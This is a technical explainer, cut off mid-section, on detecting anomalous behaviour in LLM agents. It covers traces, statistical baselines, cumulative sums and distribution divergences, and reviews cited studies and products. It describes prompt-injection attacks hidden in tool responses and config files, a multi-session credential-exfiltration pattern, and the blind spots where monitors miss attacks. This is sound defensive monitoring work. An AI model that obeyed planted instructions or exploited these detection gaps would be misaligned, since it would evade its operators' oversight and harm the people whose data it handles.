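# Detecting unusual behaviour in LLM agents over time: behavioural baselines, hierarchical detectors and sequence detectors

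## What an agent's record contains and what counts as an anomaly

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop and reading the results. Companies use them to search databases, send email, change code and file purchase requests, often with nobody watching each step. Anomaly detection is one way to supervise these agents. A detector learns a baseline, or model of normal behaviour, from records of past work, then compares new records with it and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. The method doesn't require a list of known attacks, but it does require good records, and its users have to decide which differences from the baseline matter.

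*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple clinic agent. When a patient types in symptoms, the agent calls GetSymptomKeywords, which returns the symptom words that the clinic's system accepts. It passes the matching words to RecommendOffices, which returns one or more of 18 departments. It then calls GetVisitChecklist for each recommended department and gives the patient the combined checklist. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs four calls: one to GetSymptomKeywords, one to RecommendOffices, and two to GetVisitChecklist, for orthopaedics and psychiatry. The model picks each call after reading the results so far.

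The clinic agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Agents and tool servers exchange structured messages in a format called JSON-RPC. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives a weather lookup as its example. The request contains the tool name "get_weather" and the location "New York" as an argument. The response contains the temperature and conditions as text, and a flag showing whether an error occurred.

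A trace is the ordered record of these steps in one session, from the request to the end of the task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as a sequence of tool calls, each with a name and its arguments, followed by the agent's final reply. Liu and colleagues also include what each tool returned. Tool responses matter for security because in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. A trace without tool responses contains the effects of the planted text but not the text itself.

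### Where the record comes from

Liu and colleagues collected their traces at a gateway, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The gateway logs contain each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning. Liu and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately, because confidentiality often prevents whoever monitors an agent from seeing its prompts.

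Uber instead records agent activity on the user's machine. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that reads the local databases and log files of coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code and joins the scattered entries into whole sessions. The record includes the user's request, the model's reasoning, every MCP tool call with its arguments and results, and the servers and software packages installed on the machine. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a Jira ticket (a work item in a project tracker), and the agent then reads SSH keys and makes a web request. Conventional security software on the machine records file and network activity but not the request that led to it, so an analyst cannot tell from that record alone that the agent has left its task.

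Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to build, but object that it requires changes to the programs that host agents, does not work with streamed responses and leaves out the surrounding context. Their own sensor runs only once an hour, so it suits investigation better than prevention. Uber uses separate hooks inside the tools to block serious credential leaks as they happen.

Many organisations will have neither of these and will rely on their general monitoring system. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such systems, records work in units called spans, each covering one operation. For tool calls, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name but make arguments and results opt-in, and warn that both may contain sensitive information. By default, the conventions also leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs because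 of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read them. An operator who turns on content recording can also get the model's reasoning, since OpenTelemetry's Python library has a message type for it.

| Content of the record | Gateway (Liu and colleagues) | Sensor on the user's machine (Li and colleagues) | OpenTelemetry defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool names and order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
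| Arguments | Yes | Yes | Opt-in |
| Tool responses | Yes | Yes | Opt-in |
| User's request | No | Yes | Opt-in |
| Model's reasoning | No | Yes | Opt-in |
| Installed servers and packages | No | Yes | No |

A default OpenTelemetry record is therefore enough for a detector that works from names, order and timing, but useless for one that checks content.

### Four kinds of anomaly

Sometimes a single call is suspicious whatever comes before or after it. For example, the clinic agent has file tools so that it can save the checklist if a patient asks, but it might use them to search the disk for sensitive files. Liu and colleagues produced such traces by giving the agent tasks outside its purpose and by planting commands in tool responses.

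In other cases each call is ordinary but the calls come in the wrong order. The clinic agent might fetch the orthopaedics checklist before looking up any symptom keywords. A more damaging example comes from a test Liu and colleagues ran at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. The agent normally checks its findings against the running program and then writes its report. The testers hid a payload in a configuration file in a code repository. After fetching the file, the agent wrote its reports before checking its findings, and the reports were incomplete or corrupted.

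An agent can also call tools in the usual order but with the wrong content. For example, a patient reports foot pain, and the agent looks up keywords, asks for a recommendation and fetches a checklist for ear, nose and throat. The tool names and their order match hundreds of good sessions. Only the arguments and responses show the mismatch, so this anomaly can't be detected from a record that omits them.

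Some changes are visible only across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example of an attack spread over four sessions, each of which looks like plausible work. The agent lists files in the first session, reads a configuration file in the second, summarises credentials in the third and sends a "report" to an outside address in the fourth. The agent's conversation usually resets between sessions, but files, database rows and stored memory persist and allow the attack to continue.

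A detector that sees every session can still miss attacks spread across them. Azarafrooz compared a language model that judged each session separately with one that read the users' messages from every session in a single pass. For both, the share of attacks caught was roughly half as large on scenarios rewritten so that each session looked harmless as on an easier set. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each set, and every judge came from one model family, so the result is preliminary. An agent's behaviour can also drift over weeks without an attacker, because its model, tools or users have changed.

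### Anomalous does not mean harmful

If the clinic opens a nineteenth department and adds a checklist tool for it, the first session that uses the tool will be unlike anything in the baseline. Such a change is routine, since the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. An anomaly may also be a plain fault, such as the non-malicious error Liu and colleagues mention in a triage tool that maps "cough" to psychiatry. An operator would want to know about this fault, though a security team looking for intruders might count it as a false alarm.

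Conversely, an attack can consist of ordinary steps. Del Rosario (2025) points out in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* that a call to read a file may be legitimate analysis or reconnaissance, depending on the steps around it. He trained a language model to classify traces, mostly using examples of attacks, and it labelled a routine report (query a database, generate a PDF, email it) as data exfiltration. A detector with a baseline of normal work would probably have passed the report, because that sequence would be common in the baseline. It would also have passed a data theft that used the same three steps, unless it checked the report's contents and recipient.

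### Measuring a detector

Take 100 sessions, of which 10 are anomalous, and a detector that flags 17. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Normal sessions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of anomalous sessions that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are anomalous, here 8 of 17, or 47%. An analyst who checks every alarm will find that more than half are false, even though the detector flags only 10% of normal sessions. Precision also falls as attacks become rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

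All three figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 10 anomalous and 90 normal sessions form 900 such pairs, and a detector that scores the anomalous session higher in 810 of them has an AUROC of 0.9. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs in the same way to test whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Results at a single threshold don't determine AUROC. The table above is consistent with any value from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how the scores fall within the flagged and unflagged groups.

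A detector that scores steps can have a low false-alarm rate per step but a much higher one per session, because each session contains many steps. Normal traces from Liu and colleagues' purchasing agent contain nine calls on average. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal calls, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags nearly 9% of normal nine-call sessions.

The treatment of borderline verdicts also affects the measured error rates. Del Rosario tested his classifier on 15 malicious and 15 benign traces and reported a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 67%, counting only the verdict "malicious" as an alarm. The classifier labelled the remaining six malicious and five benign traces "suspicious", and it labelled none of the 30 "benign". If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, both recall and the false-positive rate rise to 100%.

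### From system calls to tool calls

In the 1990s, security researchers recorded a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a process), collected short sequences from normal runs and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of intrusion. Researchers later applied similar reasoning to the logs that servers and cloud services write. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier survey that counted 158 papers on log analysis between 1997 and 2020, and collects a further 145 from 2020 to 2025 that use language models. The older methods relied heavily on message templates, hand-made features and patterns from past logs, so they tended to break when a software update changed the messages' wording. Work on agents openly borrows from these methods. For example, *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) replaces system calls with the structure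 of tool calls and the time between them.

The inherited method is harder to apply to agents, because the same task can legitimately produce different traces. For example, the clinic patient with two complaints can get either the orthopaedics or the psychiatry checklist first, and Liu and colleagues treat both orders as normal.

Yagubyan measured how far such variation goes. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference came from the model. Over ten runs of a task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences. To compare two sequences, Yagubyan used

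similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence),

where edit distance is the number of tool names one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The average was 0.87. For arguments he took the share of name-value pairs that two runs had in common at the same step, and the average was lower, 0.69. Vague requests widened the variation: argument agreement was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the rest. The tasks were short, mostly a few calls each, and longer work leaves more room to diverge.

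Newer models vary too. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in a customer service benchmark and a general research benchmark. They set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choices, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Even so, the agents varied the order of their actions from run to run, though they chose similar types of action. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

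The clinic example shows why the choice of measure matters. The two legitimate orders use the same tools, so comparing tool counts shows no difference, but Yagubyan's formula gives them a similarity of 0.5 because two of the four positions differ. A detector that requires a fixed order would raise an alarm on one of them, and a detector that compares exact arguments would pick up even more variation.

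Some of the variation is linked to failure. Yagubyan also checked whether the agents had completed their tasks, and found that 90% of traces were correct where tool sequences were highly similar across runs, compared with 61% where they were less similar. Differences in arguments had no significant relation to success. A baseline loose enough to include every sequence an agent has produced will probably include some of its failures.

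## Baselines built from counts, rates and timing

The simplest baseline reduces an agent's record to a few numbers, such as calls per session, and stores the range in which those numbers normally fall. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose whose behaviour to profile: one agent, a class of similar agents, or one user.
2. Choose a window, such as a session, the last 20 calls or a day.
3. Compute the same features for every past window, such as the number of calls or the average time between them.
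4. Store the normal range of each feature, usually as a mean and a standard deviation.
5. Score each new window by its distance from that range, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The right measurements for a baseline depend on the agent's work. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that thresholds shared by all agents produce false alarms on some and miss problems on others. It suggests tracking outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and cross-table joins for a data-analysis agent.

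Other products profile the user. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a detector that compares each user's spending, tool volume and error rates with that user's history, and flags work at hours when the user has never worked before. If hundreds of people share an agent, one stolen account may barely change the agent's totals but change that user's figures a lot. A profile for a class of agents draws on more data, but its normal range has to be wide enough for every agent in the class.

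Window length is also a compromise. Two malicious calls make up 10% of a 20-call window but only 1% of a 200-call window, so a long window can hide a short attack. A short window contains less data, so its features vary more from one window to the next even when nothing is wrong.

### Scoring one feature

The usual distance for a single feature is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a new value and the mean:

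z = (new value − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose a purchasing agent made 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 11, 12 and 12 calls in ten past sessions. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 2. A new session with 14 calls has a z-score of (14 − 9) ÷ 2 = 2.5, and one with 16 calls has a z-score of 3.5. A session with 3 calls has a z-score of −3, which may mean that the agent gave up early.

The upper limit depends heavily on clean past data. If the baseline includes one session in which the agent got stuck and made 119 calls, the mean rises to 19 calls and the standard deviation to about 32. The limit, set three standard deviations above the mean, then rises from 15 calls to 114, so a later runaway session of 100 calls would stay below it.

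### The thresholds that AWS suggests

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It applies them to tokens used per session, frequency of tool calls, memory growth and cost per completed task. It also suggests alarms at fixed multiples of normal:

| Problem | Suggested threshold |
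| --- | --- |
| Tool-call storm | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Token spike from a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| Growth of stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS wrote these rules to catch runaway costs, not intruders. It calls the multiples reasonable initial thresholds and gives no error rates for them.

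The two kinds of rule can disagree widely because a fixed multiple of the average doesn't depend on how much an agent normally varies. For the purchasing agent above, three times the average is 27 calls, which is nine standard deviations from the mean, so the critical alert would come long before the storm alarm. For an erratic agent whose standard deviation is as large as its mean, three times the average is only two standard deviations from the mean, so the storm alarm would come at the same point as the warning.

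### How many normal windows the rules flag

If a feature follows a normal distribution, about 4.6% of normal windows lie more than two standard deviations from the mean and about 0.27% lie more than three. If warnings start at two standard deviations and become critical at three, an agent with 1,000 normal sessions a day would set off about 46 false warnings, about three of them critical.

Those figures are for one feature. With four independent features, about 17% of normal sessions (1 − 0.954⁴) would trigger at least one warning. AWS's four cost measures aren't independent, since a session with more tokens usually costs more, so the real share would be lower, but probably well above 4.6%.

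Agent data often isn't bell-shaped either. A session can't have fewer than zero calls, but a hard task or a series of retries can add dozens, which gives the distribution a long upper tail. If session lengths follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with a mean of 10 minutes, their standard deviation is also 10 minutes. The limits two and three standard deviations above the mean are then 30 and 40 minutes, and 5.0% (e⁻³) and 1.8% (e⁻⁴) of normal sessions exceed them.

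The detector raises about as many warnings as a normal distribution predicts, but 18 false critical alerts a day instead of three. Its lower limits are negative, so it can never flag a session for being too short. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, which allows up to 25% of windows to fall more than two standard deviations from the mean and up to 11% more than three.

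A single baseline can also fail when an agent does two kinds of work. Suppose half its sessions take 4 calls and half take 20. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 8. A 12-call session gets a z-score of zero, the most normal score possible, even though the agent has never produced one. Separate profiles for the two tasks would fix this if the record shows which task the agent was doing.

When the distribution has a long tail, an operator can take logarithms before computing the z-score, or set the limits at percentiles of past windows. Percentiles work for a distribution of any shape but need a lot of data. Only about three in a thousand normal windows fall in the most extreme 0.27%, which is too few to place the limit accurately.

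### Features in use

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, define ten features that don't identify individual tools:

- the number of calls, the number of distinct tools, and the second divided by the first, called tool diversity
- the number of times the agent calls the same tool twice in a row
- the number and share of calls whose tool name contains a write-like keyword, such as "send", "delete" or "transfer"
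- the largest and the average number of arguments per call
- the largest and the average length of the tools' responses, in characters.

The clinic session with two complaints has four calls to three distinct tools, so its tool diversity is 0.75. It has one immediate repeat, because the agent fetches two checklists in a row. If the clinic adds a tool, all ten features can still be computed, whereas a count for each tool would have no history for the new tool.

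Keywords are a rough guide to what a tool does. In one benchmark, the keyword list picked out only 44% of the tools that an AI assistant labelled as changing something. Argument counts and response lengths also require a fuller record than OpenTelemetry keeps by default. Abbasi and colleagues used the ten features in a classifier trained on labelled attacks, not in a baseline of normal work. The classifier relied most on average response length, which an attacker can change if they write the response.

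*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) profiles the user behind the agent over a sliding window of 20 events. For each tool, the profile contains its share of the calls and the entropy of its arguments, a measure of how much they vary. For example, the entropy of the recipient is zero if the agent sends four emails to one address and 2 bits if it sends them to four different addresses. The profile also includes the mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the time between calls.

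Shavit combines the features into one score, the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)].

Here φ is the list of features for the new window, μ is the list of their normal means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The term λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable when there is little data. With one feature and no correction, D is the absolute value of the z-score.

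Unlike separate z-scores, D accounts for correlations between features. Suppose sessions with more calls usually use more distinct tools, with a correlation of 0.9. A session 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features has a distance of about 1.5. A session 1.5 standard deviations above average on calls and 1.5 below on distinct tools has a distance of 6.7. Separate warning thresholds of two standard deviations would miss the second session, although its combination of values is very unusual.

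### Shavit's test of behavioural profiles

The profile is an optional layer in a larger system. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a plan of permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Shavit wanted to know whether a behavioural profile would catch attacks that the plan check missed, and whether feeding the plan check's results into the profile would improve the profile.

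He used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data that agents read. The runs are only three to five calls long, too short for a 20-event window, so he joined 20 to 30 office tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. He invented twelve users, each with a different mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks and a different working speed. Each user had 24 normal sessions for training, 8 for validation and 20 for testing, plus 20 test sessions for each of three attacks:

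- **Takeover:** another person starts using the session partway through.
- **Drift:** from 40% of the way through, the tasks come more and more from another user's mix.
- **Hijack:** runs with a prompt injection replace one or two tasks.

Shavit compared two baselines. The first starts fresh in every session, updates as the session goes on and begins scoring at event 20. The second comes from the user's earlier normal sessions. The table gives the share of attack events each detector caught when it flagged 5% of normal events, so random guessing would catch 5%.

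| Detector | Takeover | Drift | Hijack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline from the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Baseline from earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Plan check alone | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

The profiles carry some information about who is using the agent. The baseline from earlier sessions has an AUROC of 0.77 on takeovers, where the plan check is no better than chance because the new person's requests produce a new plan and the calls fit it. On hijacks, the plan check catches most of the malicious calls, but the baseline can't be distinguished from guessing, probably because hijacked sessions contain about two malicious calls on average and the other events in a 20-event window are normal.

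Adding the plan check's results to the profile didn't help overall. It lowered the detection rate of the baseline from earlier sessions by 4.7 percentage points on takeovers and 3.6 on drift. It raised the rate on hijacks by 4.9 points, but the plan check alone was far better at detecting them.

Even the detector with the best takeover result would be hard to use as it stands. An average takeover lasts about 25 calls, which gives the detector many chances to flag at least one, but flagging 5% of normal events means two or three false alarms in a normal 51-call session. Session length also matters. In a first run with sessions of about 20 calls, the baseline from the current session was active on only 10% of events and did little better than chance.

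These figures come from invented users with overlapping habits, and Shavit accepts that richer behavioural data might give better results. Real users could differ more from one another, or less. The underlying runs used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a small trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so the hijack results come from an older agent that was easier to mislead.

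### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells a similar profile as the first layer of a larger detector. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical and small machine-learning models look for unusual sessions across all traffic. The second reasons over the flagged sessions and writes a verdict with an explanation, and the third can examine individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. Running the expensive analysis on only part of the traffic keeps costs down.

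The product flags five kinds of problem: tool misuse, abuse of identity or privileges, failures that spread or loop through a workflow, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth. It works on agents built with Google's Python development kit and hosted on its Agent Runtime, with logs stored in the United States. The operator must record full prompts and responses.

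Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describes a session in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue, without producing errors or breaking any explicit policy. The statistical layer of Google's system flags the session for its call volume and repetition, and the reasoning layer, a language model, classifies the activity as scraping. The system reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and a probability of 95%.

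That percentage is the system's confidence in one finding and doesn't measure how often such findings are right. A stocktaker could have a good reason to read the whole catalogue, and call counts can't distinguish that from theft. Neither Google's overview nor the article gives a recall, a false-positive rate or a test result. The overview also doesn't specify which features the first layer uses or how much history it needs. Those details matter because the second layer examines only the sessions the first one flags, so a theft that takes a normal number of calls might never reach it.

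Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that the product was in private preview, and Google's overview asks customers to request access through a form. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* contain no entry on it between 10 September and 21 October 2026. Detection runs after the agent acts and doesn't delay it, though a customer's application can fetch the findings and block later tool calls.

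### Order, content and new agents

A profile of counts does not record the order of actions. When the clinic agent fetches a checklist before looking up any symptoms, its score changes only if the timing or size of the responses also changes.

Most of these features also ignore content. The number of arguments is the same whether an email goes to a colleague or an attacker. Argument entropy comes closer to capturing content, but it measures only how much the values vary. If an agent always emails its reports to one manager, its recipient entropy is zero, and it is still zero if an attacker redirects every report to one outside address. A list of known recipients would catch the change, but it would also flag every new customer.

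A new agent has no history to compare with. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, then updating the baseline as normal behaviour changes. An agent that runs ten times a week would have only 20 sessions after two weeks. Even if the data are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 20 sessions is typically off by about 16%, so alarm limits based on it will be off too. Until there is enough data, the operator could use a profile from similar agents, but it would flag ordinary work if the new agent's job is different. If someone compromises the agent during the collection period, the attacker's activity becomes part of the baseline.

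## Detecting slow change and keeping the baseline current

A check that scores each session separately is bad at finding small, lasting changes. Suppose an agent normally reads 5 files per session, with a standard deviation of 1, and then starts reading 6 on average. A z-score alert set at three standard deviations fires only when a session has more than 8 reads. If the counts are roughly normal, only 2.3% of sessions at the new level exceed that, so the first alert takes 44 sessions on average. Lowering the threshold to 6 reads would cut the wait to about two sessions, but it would also flag 16% of normal sessions. A long run of sessions above the old average would be unusual even when no single session is, but this check misses the run because it doesn't combine results across sessions.

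### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard solution in 1954. His cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become large:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S_t reaches h.

Here x_t is the new value, m is the normal mean, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the threshold. The sum starts at zero. In this example, m = 5 file reads per session, k = 0.5 and h = 5. While the agent averages 5 reads, each session lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, but the max keeps it from going below zero. Without that floor, a long normal period would push the sum so low that a later rise would take much longer to trigger an alarm. Once the agent averages 6 reads, the sum rises by an average of 6 − 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 per session and reaches the threshold of 5 after about ten sessions. The table shows one such run, with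 invented counts that average 6.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reads | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

The alarm comes at session 10, although no session has more than 7 reads. For normally distributed counts, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 940 normal sessions, compared with one per 740 for the limit of 8 reads. The cumulative sum finds this shift about four times sooner, with slightly fewer false alarms. For a large jump, such as to an average of 8 reads, both methods take about two sessions.

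Operators usually set k to half the smallest shift they want to catch. A rise from 5 to 5.4 reads is smaller than this allowance, so the sum has no upward trend. To catch a fall in file reads, the operator needs another sum that adds m − x_t − k. Operators can also use the sum to roughly date the change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies Page's method to the text of prompts, describes the usual rule of tracing back to the last time the sum was zero. In the table, the sum was last zero at session 2, so the rule would date the change to session 3, two sessions late.

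The method depends on an accurate and stable mean. In this example, a mean estimated from 20 sessions is typically off by 0.22 reads. If the estimate is too low by that much, the sum rises more easily and false alarms occur about every 170 sessions instead of every 940. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports that in tests on simulated locomotion, the cumulative sum had a false-positive rate above 95% without any drift, because the errors of the model that predicted the agent's movements were never stable.

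It also needs enough observations after the change, and a single agent session may not provide them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares two sets of recorded runs at the same false-alarm budget. The detection rate was 38% in the first set and 57% in the second, mainly because runs in the first set continued for a median of only 4 steps after the problem began, compared with 8 in the second. For runs of matched length, the rates were 53% and 56%.

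Longer conversations don't necessarily make slow change easier to detect. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 100-turn tasks such as tracking warehouse stock, and their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. Şenol then applied five drift detectors, including the cumulative sum, to measures of answer quality such as consistency and coherence, with thresholds set on stable dialogues. None gave a reliable early warning across models. The wrong answers stayed fairly coherent and consistent with one another, so these measures changed much less than accuracy did. A single 100-turn dialogue was also so short that the detectors could find only a very large drop. An operator will usually detect slow change better by running the cumulative sum across many sessions.

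### Memory measured in seconds or in steps

Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each error and decays with a half-life set in seconds. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that the same monitor can raise alarms constantly or stop raising them, depending on how quickly the agent acts.

The simplest monitor in the study keeps a score that decays with a half-life of 150 seconds and rises by 0.15, up to a maximum of 1, whenever an action produces an error. The alarm threshold is 0.7. If the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, the score loses only 0.7% between actions, so an agent that makes errors in 4% of its actions will eventually have an average score above the threshold. If the agent acts once a minute, the score loses 24% between actions and can't exceed 0.62 even if every action is an error, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

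Modgil found the problem through a mistake in an earlier study, where the software passed the monitor a time step of zero between actions, so the scores never decayed. For the new experiment, Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs with nine different intervals between actions. The runs had 25 to 59 actions each and came from tasks in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The main monitor keeps 18 linked scores modelled on emotions, and its alarm depends on the one labelled frustration, which again has a half-life of 150 seconds and a threshold of 0.7.

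| Seconds between actions | Runs that reach the threshold | Average share of later actions at or above it | Median alarms per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 18 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 93% | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 63% | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 16% | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 3% | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | – | 0 |

The agent's actions are identical in every row. The simple error score follows the same pattern. With no time between actions, it stays at alarm level in all 20 runs, and at intervals of 60 seconds or more it never reaches the threshold. Modgil also ran a cumulative sum on the same errors, with an allowance of 0.10 per action and a threshold of 1. In each of the 20 runs, it raised the same alarms at all nine intervals. Its formula subtracts the allowance once per action and doesn't include time, so a change of pace can't affect it.

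To place real agents in the table, Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The median interval was 1.53 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds, which puts this agent in the range where the alarm stays on constantly. In the first version of the paper, Modgil applied this result to autonomous coding in general, but withdrew the claim in a correction. In a later comparison, a production coding agent with larger models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions didn't contain enough errors to keep the alarm on. Modgil expects the alarm to stay silent when agents wait for long builds or human approval, but hasn't measured this.

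Raising an alarm when the score crosses 0.7, and not raising another until it has fallen below 0.5 and crossed 0.7 again, cuts the alarms to between zero and three per run. This removes the repeated alarms at fast speeds but doesn't help at slow ones, where the score never reaches 0.7.

The experiment shows that the cumulative sum doesn't depend on the clock, but not that its alarms are correct. Only one of the runs had human labels for when someone should have stepped in, and none of the alarm rules Modgil checked against them matched convincingly. Counting steps instead of time can also miss a change in pace. If a stolen account starts ten times as many sessions per hour, and each looks normal, a sum over sessions won't rise any faster per session. Detecting the change requires a separate count of sessions per hour.

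### Comparing distributions of tool use

An agent can change which tools it uses without changing how many calls it makes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new shares P have moved from the baseline shares Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ).

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose an agent's email calls double from 10% to 20% and its searches fall to match:

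| Tool | Baseline share q | New share p | p log₂(p ÷ q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 50% | 40% | −0.129 |
| Read file | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Send email | 10% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.071 bits |

Whether 0.071 bits is a large divergence depends on the number of calls in the window. With three tools and independent calls, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.07 bits in a window of 20 calls, as large as the change in the example. In a window of 200 calls, that average falls to about 0.007 bits, so the change would stand out.

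New tools cause a different problem, because their baseline share is zero. The formula then divides by zero, and a single call makes the divergence infinite. An operator can give every tool a small minimum share, or use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them and averages the two results. If searches fall from 50% to 40% of calls and a new tool takes the 10% that searches lost, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.054 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

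An operator can also feed divergences into a cumulative sum. In a simulation in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026), drifts of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 per step triggered alarms after 7, 1 and 0 steps. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe RiskGate, which tracks separate divergences for tool calls and transaction outcomes. It sets a limit for each by simulating chance variation, then adjusts the limits so that the two checks together stay within one false-alarm budget. They haven't yet tested how well RiskGate detects drift.

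Comparing whole distributions of actions can give earlier warning than counting violations, if the agent's ordinary behaviour changes first. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, Santander's AI lab, September 2026) simulated this situation with eight categories of action, one of them prohibited. Each of the 200 episodes lasted 300 steps, with 400 sampled decisions per step. In half of them, drift began between steps 60 and 139. For the next 70 steps only the mix of permitted actions changed. Then the share of prohibited actions rose from about 1% towards 35%, and the study counted a violation as starting when that share passed 10%.

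One detector used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare all eight shares with a fixed reference, and the other monitored only the prohibited share. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 5% of clean episodes, the first detector's median warning came 65 steps before the violation, and the second's came 12 steps before.

Much of that lead comes from the simulation's design, which includes a 70-step period when only the distribution detector has anything to detect. Both detectors eventually separated drifted from clean episodes perfectly. If an agent went straight to prohibited actions, the distribution detector would lose most of its lead. That detector would also raise an alarm if the mix of permitted actions changed for a good reason, such as a new loan product. De la Chica Rodríguez and his co-authors say they constructed the drift deliberately, and their simulated agents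 are simple decision rules, not language models.

### Measuring normal variation correctly

A distance limit has to reflect how far normal data stray from the baseline by chance. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show how a seemingly reasonable way to measure this goes wrong. Their detector turns the written reasoning from each run into a list of 128 numbers. It averages the lists from approved runs (500 of them for the highest-risk agents) to get a reference, then compares that with the average of the latest 100 runs.

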